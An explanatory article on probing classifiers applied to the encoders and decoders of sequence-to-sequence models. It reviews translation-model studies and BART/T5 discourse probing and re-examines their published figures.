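# Probing the encoder and decoder of sequence-to-sequence models, and why their interaction is hard to interpret

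## Encoder-decoder models and how a probe is trained on them

An encoder-decoder model, or sequence-to-sequence model, is a neural network that maps one sequence to another, such as an English sentence to a French one, an article to its summary, or a recording of speech to a transcript. The encoder turns the whole input into a sequence of vectors. The decoder then uses those vectors and the output so far to produce the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Both parts learn from pairs of example inputs and outputs, without any programmed grammar rules. Whatever they learn about nouns, tenses or word order is stored as long lists of numbers that no human can read directly.

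Probing is a common way to find out what those numbers contain. A researcher records the vectors that one layer of the trained model produces for many sentences, then trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the words or sentences from the vectors alone. If the probe beats a stated baseline, the property is decodable from that layer. An encoder-decoder model has two networks to probe, and most of the difficulty in interpreting them arises because the decoder's vectors depend on the encoder's.

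*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the decoder-only design, which has no separate encoder, as predominant among state-of-the-art large language models. Encoder-decoder models are still used for tasks with a clear input and a clear output. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives T5 and BART as examples and says they suit translation and summarization. A newer family, Google DeepMind's *T5Gemma 2* (2025), takes images as well as text. Its encoder and decoder are the same size, with 270 million, 1 billion or 4 billion parameters each, and both start from the weights of Gemma 3, a decoder-only model.

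### One sentence through the model

An example on the T5 page of Hugging Face's documentation uses the model to translate "The weather is nice today." A natural French version is "Il fait beau aujourd'hui", literally "it makes fine today". For now, we treat every word as one token and ignore the full stop.

The usual architecture is the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its encoder looks up a vector for each English word (512 numbers in the base version), adds a second vector that marks the word's position, and passes the result through six layers. In each layer, a self-attention step updates each vector using information from every other position, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. So the vector at "nice" comes to reflect "weather" and "today" too. The encoder's output is five vectors,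 $h_1$ to $h_5$, one per English word.

The decoder also has six layers, but each contains three steps: self-attention over the French words so far, then cross-attention, then the feed-forward network. Cross-attention is the operation by which a decoder layer takes a weighted mixture of the encoder's output vectors. Let $s_t$ be the decoder's vector at position $t$ after the self-attention step. Three learned matrices produce a query from the decoder's vector, and a key and a value from each encoder vector:

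$$q_t = s_t W^Q, \qquad k_i = h_i W^K, \qquad v_i = h_i W^V$$

The dot product of the query with each key, scaled and passed through a softmax, gives weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad c_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i$$

For all positions at once, Vaswani and colleagues write this as

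$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dot products tend to grow with that length, and the division keeps the softmax out of the region where its gradients almost vanish. To invent some numbers: at the point where "beau" is due, the weights over the five English words might be 0.05, 0.20, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.05, so that $c_t$ consists mostly of the value vector for "nice" with some "weather" mixed in. The base model runs eight such operations side by side in every layer, each with keys of length 64 and matrices of its own. It joins their outputs, projects them back to 512 numbers, and adds the result to $s_t$. This addition, a residual connection, means that cross-attention supplements the vector that was already there and doesn't replace it.

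In the standard design, every decoder layer reads the output of the encoder's final layer and no other encoder layer, as *Input Combination Strategies for Multi-Source Transformer Decoder* (2018) states explicitly. In a six-layer model, decoder layers 1 and 6 both receive the output of encoder layer 6, and differ only in the matrices they apply to it. Suppose a probe finds that the tense of a verb is decodable at encoder layer 2. The decoder can access that information only if encoder layers 3 to 6 carry it forward, so a probing result for a middle encoder layer describes a representation that the decoder never reads directly.

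T5Gemma 2 differs from the standard design in how its decoder attends. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses the model, each decoder layer attends to the earlier decoder states and all the final encoder states together, under a single normalization. Google DeepMind calls this merged attention. The decoder still uses only the encoder's final layer, but the weights on French and English words now sum to one together, so more attention to the output so far leaves less for the source. In the standard design, the weights over the source sum to one by themselves, regardless of self-attention.

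### The prefix

The decoder's other source is the prefix, the output tokens already given to it when it predicts the next one. The model defines the probability of a whole translation $y$ of a source sentence $x$ as a product of next-token probabilities, each of which depends on the source and the prefix:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

During training the full French sentence is available, and two devices stop the decoder from simply copying the answer. A causal mask sets the attention scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. The mask still lets each position see its own input, so the training code also shifts the decoder's input by one place. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the arrangement for T5: a start marker goes in front of the target sentence on its way into the decoder,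 and an end marker goes onto the end of the sequence that the decoder has to predict. For the example the positions line up like this:

| Decoder position | Newest token in the prefix | Token to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | Il |
| 2 | Il | fait |
| 3 | fait | beau |
| 4 | beau | aujourd'hui |
| 5 | aujourd'hui | end marker |

Without the shift, position 3 would have "beau" as its input and "beau" as its target, and there would be nothing to learn.

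Feeding the decoder the correct tokens instead of its own predictions is called teacher forcing. If the half-trained model predicts "est" at position 2, the decoder still receives "fait" at position 3. Teacher forcing keeps training stable and lets the hardware compute all five positions in one pass. When the finished model translates a new sentence, there is no correct answer to feed in, so each predicted token joins the prefix for the next step, even if it is wrong.

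### What a probe is and how to train one

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight trained classifiers on the hidden states of a translation model. *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2017) probed both the encoder and the decoder.

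Belinkov's review also supplies a compact notation. The original model is a function $f$ that maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$, here an English sentence to a French one. The representation of $x$ at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$. A probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to $\hat{z}$, a prediction of some property $z$ such as the part of speech of each word. There are two datasets, the translation pairs $\mathcal{D}_O$ on which $f$ learned its task and the labelled sentences $\mathcal{D}_P$ for the probe, and the result of the experiment is a score

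$$\mathrm{Perf}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$$

with four arguments. People tend to quote such a score as a fact about the model alone. A different probe, or a different set of labelled sentences, would give a different number for the same encoder.

The researcher first freezes $f$. Belinkov (2018) stresses in his doctoral thesis, *On Internal Language Representations in Deep Learning*, that back-propagation, the procedure that adjusts weights to reduce error, applies only to $g$. If the weights of $f$ also changed, the experiment would measure how well the translation model can learn part-of-speech tagging rather than what it learned from translating. Because the frozen model doesn't change, the researcher needs to run the labelled sentences through it only once, storing the vectors from each layer of interest.

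The label belongs to a word, but most models split words into pieces. The English-German model of Vaswani and colleagues, for example, had a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 pieces. If "aujourd'hui" becomes three pieces, the researcher has to use the vector of one piece or average all three, and this choice can affect the result. For a property of a whole sentence, Zhang and colleagues describe similar options, either using one designated token, such as the last, or averaging over all positions. Belinkov and colleagues did not have to make this choice for words, because their models produced one vector per word, either from a table of words or from a small network that built it from the word's letters.

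Then the probe itself. A linear probe multiplies the vector $h$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a softmax:

$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimize the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability the probe assigns to the correct label. Belinkov and colleagues used a slightly larger probe, with one hidden layer of typically 500 units between the vector and the labels. They trained it on batches of 16 and stopped once the error on a separate development set had not improved for five passes through the data. Their hand-annotated Arabic data had about 500,000 words for training, 63,000 for development and 62,000 for testing.

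The probe must not have trained on those test words, and its accuracy on them needs to be compared with a baseline. A simple one is the majority baseline, which predicts from label frequencies and ignores the vectors. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) reports that linear probes on encoder representations beat that baseline in every case it tested for morphology, the internal structure of words. But the baseline is easy to beat, and a probe may do so partly by memorizing which words carry which labels.

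### How large should the probe be?

The Arabic part-of-speech set in the 2017 study has 42 tags. A linear probe from a 512-number vector to 42 tags has

$$512 \times 42 + 42 = 21{,}546$$

parameters: one weight for each pair of input number and tag, and one bias per tag. (The study's own network was an LSTM, an older recurrent design, with vectors of 500 numbers, so the 512 here is the Transformer's.) A hidden layer of 512 units adds $512 \times 512 + 512 = 262{,}656$ parameters and brings the total to 284,202, about thirteen times as many. The label set matters just as much, though. The same Arabic data has 1,969 full morphological tags, which encode further grammatical features along with the part of speech, and a linear probe for those needs 1,010,097 parameters. That is twice the number of hand-annotated training words, so "linear" doesn't mean "small".

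A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the vector's entries for each label and picks the label with the largest sum, so it cannot capture interactions between features. If one direction in the vector records whether a subject is singular or plural and another records the same for the verb, a linear probe can read off either one. But it cannot read off whether the two agree, because no weighted sum separates the two matching cases from the two mismatched ones. A probe with one hidden layer can separate them.

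Researchers disagree about whether a probe should have that extra power. Belinkov and colleagues argued that if a representation is good, a non-linear classifier should be able to extract the useful information in it. They also tried a linear probe and saw similar trends at lower accuracy. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, whom Belinkov quotes in his review, worried that a complex probe will infer features the network itself never uses. In his thesis, Belinkov explains that a probe that is too weak misses information that is there, while one that is too strong finds patterns the model cannot exploit. He settled on a probe with a single hidden layer as a compromise.

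There is also an argument from information theory for using the strongest probe available. The mutual information between a representation $\mathbf{h}$ and a property $\mathbf{z}$ is

$$I(\mathbf{h};\mathbf{z}) = H(\mathbf{z}) - H(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{h})$$

where $H(\mathbf{z})$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{h})$ the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. The expected cross-entropy of a probe on fresh data can never fall below $H(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{h})$. So every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. This is roughly the position of Pimentel and colleagues as the review reports it.

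The encoder computes its vectors from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the parts of speech than the sentence did, and a strong enough classifier could tag the raw words. Whether the vectors contain this information is therefore less interesting than how easily it can be extracted, which the encoder can change. A linear probe is a reasonable way to test this, at least at the encoder's final layer, because the decoder's keys and values are themselves linear functions of the same vectors. If a linear probe can find a property there, $W^K$ and $W^V$ could pick it up in one step, but the probe doesn't show whether they do.

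### Choices that only a decoder probe forces

For the encoder, $f_l(x)$ fully describes what the researcher has to record, which is the vectors the model produces when given the labelled sentence $x$. A decoder state depends on the prefix as well as the source, so the notation needs a second argument, such as $f_l(x, y_{<t})$, and the researcher has to choose $y$.

Belinkov and colleagues used teacher forcing, which gives the decoder the correct target words one by one. Every model in a comparison then receives the same text, and the labels can be prepared in advance. However, the decoder's states may come from prefixes the model would never have written. Letting the decoder generate freely avoids this, but if it writes "Le temps est beau aujourd'hui" instead of the reference translation, the prepared labels no longer fit. An automatic tagger then has to supply new ones, and two models under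 comparison are in effect tested on different text. Belinkov and colleagues also needed an automatic tagger in their 2017 study, even with teacher forcing, because they knew of no parallel corpus with hand-checked tags.

A researcher may want to probe a model like T5 or BART for a property of an input text that has no target text. The researcher can feed the decoder either a copy of the input or just the start marker. With the start marker alone, the decoder can get information about the text only through cross-attention, but with a copy, it can compute the property without using the encoder's output.

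Because of the one-place shift, researchers must also choose which decoder vector represents a word. In the encoder, the vector at "nice" is the obvious representation of "nice". In the decoder, "beau" could be represented by the vector at position 4, where "beau" is the newest input, or at position 3, where the model is about to produce it. At position 4, the residual connections carry the word's own embedding up through the layers, so the probe can do well by identifying the word and assigning its usual tag. At position 3, the decoder has not yet received the word, so the probe has to predict an adjective from "Il fait" and any information passed from the English. Belinkov's thesis defines the decoder state at step $t$ as the one that has taken in word $t$ and predicts word $t+1$. Under another convention, the same index would refer to the neighbouring state, so two papers that both report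 "decoder part-of-speech accuracy" could be measuring recognition in one case and prediction in the other.

Averaging over positions raises a related problem in the decoder, because it mixes states that have access to different amounts of the output sentence. The first state has access to only the start marker of the output, while the last has access to the whole sentence. Averaging encoder vectors doesn't raise this problem, since each one can draw on the complete input.

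The last choice is where inside the layer to take the state. For decoder-only models, Zhang and colleagues list both the state halfway through a layer, after attention, and the state at the layer's end as targets for probes. An encoder layer also has such a midpoint, but the information before and after it comes from the same input sentence. In a decoder layer, the vectors just before and just after cross-attention can contain information from different sources. The difference is clearest in the first layer, where the state before cross-attention depends only on the French prefix, so a probe there measures how much of the property the prefix can supply after one round of self-attention. From the second layer on, the state before cross-attention already includes information from the encoder, passed up by the layer below, so it no longer isolates the prefix. In T5Gemma 2, merged attention handles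 both sources in one operation, so no layer has a state between the two to probe.

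## Probe comparisons of encoder and decoder in translation models

Researchers developed methods for probing encoder-decoder models by studying translation systems, mostly between 2016 and 2020. The studies in this section are part of that work, and nearly all of them probe LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time and carry a state from each word to the next. Transformers have since replaced LSTMs, so the accuracies below don't apply to current systems. But researchers still use the same experimental designs and can still misread them in the same ways.

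### Source syntax in the encoder

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, asked whether an encoder picks up grammar as a by-product of learning to translate. Their models had two LSTM layers of 1,000 units and no attention, so the decoder received nothing from the source except the encoder's state after the last word. A probe on that state therefore tests exactly what the encoder passes to the decoder, unlike in most later studies.

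They first tested for voice, labelling 10,000 English sentences as active or passive. They trained a logistic regression (a linear probe) on the encoder states of 9,000 sentences and tested it on the other 1,000. With an English-French encoder, the probe was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 82.8% for always answering "active". With an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its English input, it was right only 82.7% of the time.

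The autoencoder's vector must contain information about the sentence's voice, even though the linear probe couldn't recover it. In the main experiments the autoencoder reproduced its input with a BLEU score of 89.11 (BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences an output shares with a reference text), and a sentence copied almost word for word keeps its voice. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the same thing about parse trees, since one could always run the autoencoder's decoder to recover the sentence and then parse it. Their results are about how accessible the grammar is in the vector.

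They also probed for tense, the top-level pattern of the sentence (such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase), each word's part of speech and the smallest phrase around each word. On voice and tense, the translation encoders scored about 95%, roughly the same as a network trained to parse, while the autoencoders scored near the majority baseline. On the other three properties, every model beat the baseline, and the translation encoders did much better than the autoencoders.

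To probe for whole parse trees, they froze each encoder and trained a new decoder to write out the tree as a string of labels and brackets. This decoder is a much stronger probe than logistic regression, so they relied on comparisons between models rather than absolute scores. The French and German translation encoders scored 79.27 and 80.34 on labelled F1, a measure of how many phrases are correct, while the autoencoder scored 59.35 and the dedicated parser 89.61. These scores cover only trees with the right number of words. The translation encoders produced such trees for fewer than half of the 2,416 test sentences, mostly short ones. Tree edit distance, the average number of changes needed to correct a tree, covers nearly all the sentences and gives the same ranking. The translation encoders scored about 17 to 18, the autoencoder 31.25 and the parser 11.50.

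### Arabic tags on both sides

Belinkov and colleagues extended the comparison to models with attention and to the decoder. They trained two-layer LSTM translation models on TED talk transcripts and used the one-hidden-layer probe described earlier to predict parts of speech.

Comparing the two halves of one model is awkward, because in an Arabic-English system the encoder represents Arabic words and the decoder English ones, and tagging English is a different task from tagging Arabic. Belinkov and colleagues kept the language fixed and changed the model. Their encoder figures come from an Arabic-English system and their decoder figures from an English-Arabic system, so both probes tag Arabic words. They then trained both systems again without attention. The revised version of their paper gives these results:

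| | Encoder accuracy, Arabic-English model (%) | Decoder accuracy, English-Arabic model (%) | BLEU, Arabic-English | BLEU, English-Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With attention | 89.62 | 86.71 | 24.69 | 13.37 |
| Without attention | 74.10 | 85.54 | 11.88 | 5.04 |

With attention, the encoder's accuracy is 2.91 points higher than the decoder's. But the two accuracies come from separate networks trained in opposite directions, one with nearly twice the BLEU score of the other. The table never compares an encoder with the decoder that reads from it. The encoder also doesn't always score higher. In the same paper, probes for German tags reached 93.54% on the encoder of a German-English model and 94.3% on the decoder of an English-German one. For Czech, the encoder scored higher, at 75.71% compared with 71.9% for the decoder.

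Probe accuracy can depend more on the choice of labels than on whether the probe is applied to the encoder or the decoder. All the figures in the table use tags from an automatic tagger, on the same kind of text as the translation data. When Belinkov and colleagues trained and tested a probe for the same Arabic encoder on hand-annotated tags from another corpus, accuracy was 80.31%, a drop more than three times as large as the encoder-decoder gap.

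The row without attention is more informative. Removing attention lowers English-Arabic BLEU by 62% but the decoder's probe accuracy by only 1.17 points, so this accuracy is a poor measure of how well the decoder translates. Under teacher forcing, the decoder has just received the Arabic word that the probe must tag, with or without attention.

Encoder accuracy, by contrast, drops by 15.52 points without attention. Belinkov and colleagues report this drop without testing for a cause. A plausible explanation is that attention lets the decoder access the encoder's vector for each word separately, so training favours vectors that describe individual words. Without attention, the decoder receives only the encoder's final state, and earlier vectors affect the translation only through that state. If this is right, a probe on the encoder partly measures how the decoder accesses the encoder's vectors.

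Decoder accuracy and translation quality also move in opposite directions when the models build their input vectors from letters instead of looking up whole words. The English-Arabic decoder's accuracy rises from 86.71% to 91.11%, but BLEU falls from 13.37 to 13.00. The decoder uses letters only for its input words and still chooses its output from a list of whole words. The letters would therefore help a probe recognize the current word without helping the model choose the next one.

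### Why the decoder result changed

In the ACL 2017 proceedings version of this paper, Belinkov and colleagues reported a "huge drop" from encoder to decoder and concluded that the decoder learns very little about word structure because attention takes over much of its work. In the revised version, they instead describe the two networks' representations as similar in quality.

| Decoder accuracy on Arabic tags (%) | ACL version | Revised version |
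|---|---|---|
| Whole words, with attention | 43.93 | 86.71 |
| Whole words, without attention | 50.38 | 85.54 |
| Letters, with attention | 44.54 | 91.11 |

The encoder accuracies and BLEU scores are identical in both versions, so the translation models presumably didn't change. The decoder results differ enough to reverse the effect of attention. Removing it raised decoder accuracy by 6.45 points in the earlier version but lowers it slightly in the revised one. A note on the first page of the revised version mentions updated results and discussion in the decoder section but gives no reason.

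Judging by the appendix of the revised version, the original experiment appears to have paired each decoder vector with the label of the following word, though the paper never confirms this. Belinkov and colleagues added a table there for a different task, predicting the tag of the *next* word from the decoder's current vector. The accuracies are 53.6% for English-German, 36.3% for English-Czech, 53.3% for German-English, 54.1% for French-English and 43.9% for English-Arabic. The ACL version gives the first four numbers as the decoder's ordinary part-of-speech accuracies, and the last matches its headline 43.93 after rounding. In the French example from the previous section, the probe would have had to predict the tag of "aujourd'hui" from the vector at position 4, where "beau" is the newest input.

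If so, both sets of numbers are usable, but they measure different things. From the decoder's vector, a probe can identify the part of speech of the word the decoder has just read about 87% of the time, and that of the next word about 44%. The old attention effect would also make sense, because without attention the decoder's recurrent state has to carry more of the source sentence and might therefore contain more information about the next word.

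The appendix goes too far in concluding that the current vector "cannot be used" to predict the next tag. An accuracy of 43.9% is more than twice the 20% majority baseline that the ACL version gives for the decoder. Its explanation, that the final softmax layer does most of the work of prediction, is also hard to accept as it stands. That layer works like a linear probe, so a probe with a hidden layer should be able to find much of the same information in the vector, unless the recorded vector comes from a point before attention has added its contribution from the source. (The same paragraph gives 85.54% as the next-word result without attention. This is the current-word figure and seems to be a slip for 50.38%.)

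The 2020 journal extension, *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, specifies which decoder state represents each target word. The researchers fed the word to the decoder as the previously predicted word and recorded the resulting state, so their decoder probes tested recognition. They used linear probes to compare German, Czech and Russian encoders, from models translating into English, with decoders for the same languages. They found no notable trend. In several cases the decoder did better, even though it reads only from left to right and the encoder reads in both directions.

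The article lists a morphological tagging accuracy of 78.9% for a Czech-English model and 81.8% for an English-Czech one. Its data has no morphological tags for English, so the higher figure must come from the Czech decoder. The encoder scored lower even though its probe received twice as much input: 4,000 numbers per word, compared with 2,000 for the decoder's probe, when the researchers joined the states of all four layers.

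Training on several languages affected the encoder and decoder differently. With four source languages, the encoder's Czech accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.1%. With four target languages, the decoder's Czech accuracy stayed at 81.8%, and decoder accuracy fell slightly across languages. Doubling the size of the word vectors and LSTM states in these multilingual models raised Czech accuracy to 84.0% in the encoder and 84.6% in the decoder. English-Czech BLEU fell from 22.3 to 21.8 with the extra languages, then rose to 23.7 with the larger model, so translation quality and decoder accuracy moved in roughly the same direction here.

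The researchers saw no clear difference between the encoder and decoder, so they reported mostly encoder results from then on. They had little choice for semantic properties, because no standard tools existed to label the target side of parallel text. Most of their findings about syntax and meaning are therefore about encoders.

### Which layers hold which properties

In the 2017 experiments, parts of speech were easier to decode from the encoder's first layer than from its second. For word-based models translating into English, Belinkov and colleagues give:

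| Source language | Word vectors (%) | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 91.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| French | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Czech | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.7 |

Yet adding a second layer improved Arabic-Hebrew translation by 1.11 BLEU with whole words and 0.56 with letters. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that lower layers mainly capture word structure and higher ones meaning. The probe scores drop only slightly from layer 1 to layer 2, by 0.1 to 1.3 points here, and they compare two layers inside one model, while the BLEU scores compare two models. A two-layer model still has its first layer, so it can translate better without losing information about word structure.

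Shi and colleagues had already found something similar. Parts of speech and phrase labels were easier to decode from the lower of their two layers, while sentence-level properties, especially tense, were easier to decode from the upper one.

The pattern is clearer with four layers. In the 2020 article, layer 1 was best for predicting morphological tags in both encoders and decoders. For syntax, the researchers joined the vectors of two words known to be related and trained a probe to predict the relation, such as subject or object. Layer 4 did best in most encoders. This seems to be largely because of the distance between the words. As the words moved further apart, accuracy fell by up to 25% in the lower layers but by less than 5% in the higher layers. In untrained networks, accuracy fell sharply after the first layer, so stacking layers doesn't produce the pattern by itself.

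Assigning grammar to the lower layers and meaning to the higher ones is still too simple. On semantic tags, which distinguish, for example, a person's name from a place name, an English-French encoder scored 87.8%, 87.4%, 87.9% and 88.4% at layers 1 to 4. A probe on all layers together beat the best single layer for both morphology and syntactic relations, so each property is spread over several layers.

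These results are from LSTMs, but there is early evidence that the encoder pattern carries over to Transformers. In 2018, Raganato and Tiedemann probed the encoders of Transformer translation models, but not the decoders. According to the 2020 article, they found parts of speech and shallow syntax mainly in lower layers and semantic tags in higher ones. Tagging probes don't measure how accurately each layer already predicts the translated word.

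### What the target language does to the encoder

If an encoder learns what its decoder needs, the target language should affect what a probe finds in it. Hebrew and Arabic have similar systems of word formation, so one might expect a model that translates Arabic into Hebrew to represent Arabic word structure especially well. Belinkov and colleagues tested this by training models on the same Arabic sentences with different translations. The appendix of *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* gives the numbers for word-based models:

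| Target language | Arabic part of speech (%) | Arabic morphology (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.21 | 67.18 | 23.8 |
| German | 78.85 | 65.91 | 11.49 |
| Hebrew | 78.13 | 64.87 | 9.51 |
| Arabic (autoencoder) | 67.21 | 55.63 | 80.43 |

Contrary to that expectation, the best Arabic representations come from translating into English, which has the least morphology of the four target languages. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the Arabic-English model is simply better, as its higher BLEU score might indicate. That may be so, but BLEU isn't comparable across target languages. It counts a word with the wrong ending as a miss, and a system translating into Hebrew has many more endings to get wrong than one translating into English.

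A high BLEU score doesn't guarantee good representations. The autoencoder has by far the highest score but the worst representations, 11 points below even the Hebrew model on parts of speech. Translating a word often requires the model to work out what kind of word it is, which copying doesn't. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale with other source languages. Tagging accuracy for German is 93.5% when the model translates into English, 92.7% when it translates into Arabic, and 89.3% when it copies the German.

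Differences between real target languages are small by comparison, and even smaller for English syntax and meaning. Shi and colleagues saw no large difference between their French and German encoders. In the 2020 article, probes on all encoder layers predicted detailed syntactic categories of English words with 91.6% accuracy for a German target, 91.3% for French, 91.2% for Spanish and 89.9% for Czech. For semantic tags at layer 4, encoders trained with Arabic, Spanish, French and Russian targets scored between 88.1% and 88.6%, while an English autoencoder with a BLEU score of 96.6 scored 82.1%. It is unsettled whether the ordering by target language holds for morphology in general. According to the article, Bisazza and Tump ran a similar experiment in 2018 with finer-grained tags and got conflicting results.

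### When the encoder has the information and the translation lacks it

The gap between decoder probe results and translation quality in the English-Arabic experiments can also appear on the encoder side. Vanmassenhove, Du and Way (2017), in *Investigating 'Aspect' in NMT and SMT*, studied verb aspect, the difference between presenting an event as a completed whole and as ongoing. English often leaves this unmarked. "He made dinner" can become "Hizo la comida" in Spanish if he finished, or "Hacía la comida" if he was in the middle of it. French requires a similar choice between two past tenses, and the clue may be anywhere in the sentence. "I owned a car" becomes "Je possédais une voiture", but adding "for two years" at the end changes the verb to "J'ai possédé".

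This makes aspect a harder test than voice. As Vanmassenhove and colleagues point out, English marks the passive with particular verb forms, so an encoder could pass a voice probe just by preserving those forms. For aspect, it may have to combine the verb with the rest of the sentence.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the English encoding vectors to predict the correct French or Spanish tense, and it reached 90% accuracy. How good this is depends partly on how evenly the tenses are distributed. The translations did not fully reflect that result, and they conclude that part of the aspectual information is lost during decoding.

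To say that the tense information is "lost" may be too specific. The probe was trained only to predict tense, whereas the decoder had to learn to produce every word of the translation. Some of the information might never reach the decoder's states, or it might reach them but have too little influence on the choice of verb, for instance because the French words already written favour the other tense. The 2020 article acknowledges a related limit, which is that its results are correlational and don't show whether a model relies on the properties that probes find. A probe on the decoder's state just before it produces the verb would help to separate the two explanations. If that probe recovered the correct tense in sentences where the model gets it wrong, then the information reached the decoder but the model didn't use it properly.

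## Probe comparisons in BART, T5 and speech models

BART and T5 avoid the language mismatch that makes the encoder and decoder of a translation model hard to compare. Both are trained mainly to repair damaged English text. The encoder receives a passage with parts missing or scrambled, and the decoder supplies the original wording. A researcher can therefore run the same English sentences through both halves of one model and compare the probe scores directly.

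### Seven discourse tasks

Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021) made this comparison in *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models* for discourse, the way clauses and sentences connect into a longer text. They probed four encoder-only models (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA), one decoder-only model (GPT-2) and two encoder-decoder models (BART and T5). Each model has twelve layers. In BART and T5, layers 1 to 6 are the encoder and layers 7 to 12 are the decoder.

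Three of the seven tasks come from rhetorical structure theory, which describes a text as a tree. The leaves are discourse units, typically clauses or sentences. Each link between units has a relation, such as cause or elaboration, and distinguishes the central part (the nucleus) from the supporting part (the satellite). The three tasks were to mark the boundaries between units in running text, to decide which of two parts was the nucleus, and to name the relation from 18 options. The other four tasks were to pick the next sentence from four candidates, to restore the order of three to seven shuffled sentences, to choose the connective (such as "while" or "although") that joins two clauses, and to pick the right one of two endings for a four-sentence story.

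The models stayed frozen, and the probe was a multilayer perceptron, a small network with at least one hidden layer. For BART and T5, Koto and colleagues averaged the vectors over each sentence or clause before passing them to the probe. They did not average them for segmentation, the task of marking boundaries, because the probe had to classify each token separately.

They concluded that RoBERTa and BART capture discourse best overall, but BART only in its encoder. Their suggested explanation was that BART's decoder concentrates on generating text and is therefore worse at understanding it. The full results in the paper's appendix give a different picture. These are the scores of the best encoder layer and the best decoder layer on each English task:

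| Task | BART encoder | BART decoder | T5 encoder | T5 decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next sentence | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Sentence ordering | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Connective | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Nucleus or satellite | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Relation | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Segmentation | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Story ending | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

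(Sentence ordering is a rank correlation, segmentation an F1 score, and the rest are accuracies.)

BART's encoder and decoder score within 0.01 of each other on five of the seven tasks. The connectives test has 1,000 examples, so a difference of 0.01 is ten examples, well within sampling error. The decoder does slightly better on story endings, and it does much worse only on segmentation.

The published conclusion rests on an average over the tasks. Koto and colleagues first rescaled each task so that the worst of the 84 scores (seven models with twelve layers each) became 0 and the best became 1. For layer $l$ of model $m$, with $s_k$ the score on task $k$, the average is

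$$\bar{s}_{m,l} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7} \frac{s_k(m,l) - \min s_k}{\max s_k - \min s_k}$$

Recalculated from the rounded scores, the seven-task average is about 0.85 for BART's best encoder layer and 0.80 for its best decoder layer. Segmentation alone adds about 0.08 to the encoder's lead, which is more than the whole gap of 0.05, so the other six tasks together favour the decoder. Without segmentation, the best encoder layer averages 0.86 and the best decoder layer 0.88. Averaging over all six layers of each half, instead of taking the best, gives the same reversal. The encoder averages 0.79 and the decoder 0.75 with segmentation, but 0.77 and 0.82 without it.

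Later work has nevertheless repeated the original conclusion in a stronger form. In their 2025 survey, Palikhe and colleagues write that BART's encoder is best on connectives, nucleus-or-satellite decisions and relations, while the decoder does "comparatively poorly". On these tasks, the best encoder and decoder layers are level, and the decoder's average across its six layers is one to two points higher than the encoder's. Koto and colleagues had hypothesised that decoder layers are less suited to understanding because they focus on generation, but Palikhe and colleagues present this as an explanation.

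The survey's account of probing in encoder-decoder models covers only one other study, by Li, Nye and Andreas, on how these models represent the changing states of entities in a text. Palikhe and colleagues do warn that cross-attention complicates the analysis of internal representations. This also applies to the discourse results, because when a decoder layer matches the encoder's score on relations, the score doesn't show whether the layer computed them from its own input or received them from the encoder.

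### Why segmentation might drop in the decoder

BART's segmentation score falls from 0.62 at the last encoder layer to 0.10 at the first decoder layer, then recovers to 0.47 at the last decoder layer. The drop may be better explained by how the researchers ran the decoder than by a general weakness at discourse, which would be expected to hurt the relation and connective scores too. This explanation is an inference from the scores.

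The paper doesn't specify what text the decoder received. It may have been a copy of the encoder's input, with the usual one-place shift.

Suppose the researchers did use a shifted copy, and the text contains "She stayed home because it rained". The second discourse unit starts at "because", so the probe should mark a boundary there. In the encoder, the vector at that position can include information from "because" and everything after it. In the decoder, the latest word available at that position is "home", because the causal mask blocks the rest of the text. Unless the decoder gets the next word from the encoder, the probe has to predict the boundary before "because" appears. On the other tasks, the researchers averaged over whole sentences or clauses, and moving every word by one place barely changes an average. The shift would therefore explain why performance collapses only on segmentation.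 It would also fit the recovery in the upper layers, where the decoder's vectors come closer to predicting the next token.

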